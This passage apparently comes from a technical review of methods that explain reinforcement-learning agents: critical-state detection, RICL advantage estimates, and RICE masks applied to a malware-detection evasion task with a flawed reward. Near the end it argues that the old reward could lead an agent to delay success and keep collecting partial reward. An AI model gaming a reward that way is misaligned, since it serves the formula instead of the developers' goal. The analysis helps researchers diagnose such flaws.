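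This explanation is more plausible because of how the researchers collected the episodes. They used an optimal policy that plans by search, and added episodes from a policy that explores at random. If most of the failures came from the random explorer, the return predictor could succeed partly by recognising aimless movement. On the test episodes, the predictor was right 98.7% of the time with all the frames, 98.4% with the frames the detector marked and 55.6% with the others. The marked frames therefore contain nearly all the information the predictor needs, but this does not show that the agent's actions in those frames determined the result.

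Replaying the episodes with different actions could show which steps are critical, although the results might not match the labels. An optimal planner can usually recover from one wrong move, so replacing single actions might find hardly any critical steps.

Another experiment used two policies with a known difference. Both reached the ball, but one always entered a wrong room after taking the key. The researchers trained the predictor to tell which policy had produced an episode, and the detector gave its highest confidence to the states inside that room. This is a clearer test because the right answer does not depend on anyone's view of what matters. It shows that the method can find a known difference between policies, though the evidence is a picture rather than a measured success rate.

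### Critical states calculated from exact values

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* calculates its reference answer instead of asking people for one. The task takes place in a corridor of ten cells, with a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent, a language model with 8 billion parameters, can move left, move right, pick up the key or unlock the door.

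The corridor is small enough to list every state. If P holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, and R holds the rewards, the exact values are

V = (I − γP)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. These values give the advantage of each action. (The paper prints the advantage formula with its sign reversed.) The researchers then calculate an improved policy,

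π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/β),

where β limits how far the policy can change. A state's critical score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the improved policy and the original one. The score depends on the reward only through the advantage, so it passes the shaping test.

The score also depends on how well the agent already acts. With β = 1, a key-and-door agent that opens the door half the time gets a score of 0.11 at step 4. The score falls to 0.013 if the agent opens the door 95% of the time, and to zero if it always does. The trained agent in the recorded episode would therefore have no critical steps.

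RICL, the method under test, estimates the advantages without the exact values. A second language model, the reflector, reads what happened after a given state and writes advice about what to do there. The researchers add this advice to the agent's prompt and measure how much the probability of each action changes.

In the corridor, the exact scores have two peaks, one where the agent should start moving towards the key and one where it should pick the key up. They don't peak where the agent should open the door, presumably because the language model already does that reliably. RICL's scores peak in the same two places. When the researchers instead showed a language model 1,000 episodes and asked it to name the critical state, it named only the pickup. They think it missed the other state because it overlooked how the agent behaves.

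This is stronger evidence than a match with human labels, because the reference includes a weakness of this agent that an annotator could easily miss. But it comes from one agent in one corridor, and the comparison is a plot with no numerical measure of agreement. Language models also learn from their training text that keys open doors. A task with less familiar rules, such as a door that opens only when a lamp is lit, would show how much RICL depends on what the language model learned from text.

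The study also reports that RICL needed about 10 episodes to estimate the advantages as accurately as ordinary Monte Carlo sampling with about 1,000. When the number of episodes rose from 10,000 to a million, the mean squared error of the Monte Carlo estimates fell only from 0.049 to 0.045. Random error alone would have shrunk by a factor of 100, so most of the error must have another cause. One possible cause is that the agent almost never takes certain actions, which leaves too few samples to estimate their values.

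### Two design flaws in the file-modification task

All these tests take the reward as given, but the reward itself can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues describe such a case in the malware task they used to test RICE. The agent can modify a file up to ten times, and a detector gives the file a score c after each change. If c falls below a threshold, the agent succeeds and receives 10. Otherwise its reward is

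r_t = c₀ − c_t,

the total drop in the detector's score since the start of the episode.

Cheng and colleagues noticed an episode in which the agent repeated the same action several times for similar rewards, but RICE's mask gave a high importance score only to the first. They had also found that retraining the agent with ordinary PPO helped less than they expected. These observations led them to examine the reward, and they found two flaws in it.

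The reward measured progress from the original file, not from the previous version, so an action that changed nothing could still earn the reward for an earlier improvement. Many intermediate rewards were also close to zero, which gave PPO little to learn from.

The mask could separate actions that earned equal rewards. For example, suppose the first action lowers the detector's score from 0.9 to 0.7, repeating it has no further effect, and the replacement action has no effect.

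| Action replaced | Reward, step 1 | Reward, step 2 | Reward, step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| First | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

All three actions earn 0.2, but the total falls only when the first is replaced. A mask that preserves the return can therefore randomise the other two, even though it learned from the flawed reward.

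Cheng and colleagues found both flaws by inspecting the reward, although they present the case as a discovery made with RICE. The importance scores did draw attention to the repeated actions, but a list of the agent's actions and rewards would also have shown the repeated rewards. The mismatch between rewards and importance scores could not have proved that anything was wrong, because equal rewards and unequal importance are normal in CartPole. The clue to the near-zero rewards came from the weak retraining results, not from the importance scores.

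Cheng and colleagues corrected the reward by making it depend only on the current and next states and multiplying the intermediate rewards by 3. A new agent trained with the corrected reward succeeded in 72.0% of runs, compared with 42.2% under the old reward. The comparison is fair because the success rate does not depend on the reward formula. Correcting the reward also helped more than RICE's retraining, which had reached 57.5% under the old reward. But both corrections were made at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

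### Scores from a flawed reward

An importance score based on the return inherits any flaw in the reward. Under the old formula, the agent is rewarded for an improvement again at every later step until the episode ends. In a ten-step episode where the agent never succeeds, a drop of 0.2 at the first step adds 2.0 to the return, while the same drop at the ninth adds 0.4. The earlier change would look five times as important, although both have the same effect on the file.

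Cheng and colleagues do not give the corrected formula, but a natural choice would be to reward the drop since the previous step, c_{t−1} − c_t, which would reward the two changes equally. This would be potential-based shaping with −c as the potential, except that it omits the discount factor and lets an agent that fails keep its partial credit.

The old reward could even make delaying success worthwhile. If the detector's score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, the agent receives 0.3 for each step it waits. With γ = 0.99, postponing the reward of 10 by one step lowers its discounted value by only 0.1. An agent that had learned to wait would lose some of its return if a replacement action ended the episode early, so the waiting steps could get high importance scores. Those scores would be faithful to the agent's return and would give a developer a reason to suspect the reward.

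A high score for a pointless action could come from a flaw in the reward or from an error in the explanation method. To tell which, an investigator can replace the action and record both the return and whether the agent completes the task. If the return changes but the success rate does not, the step matters only to the reward as written, and the investigator can then check the reward formula.
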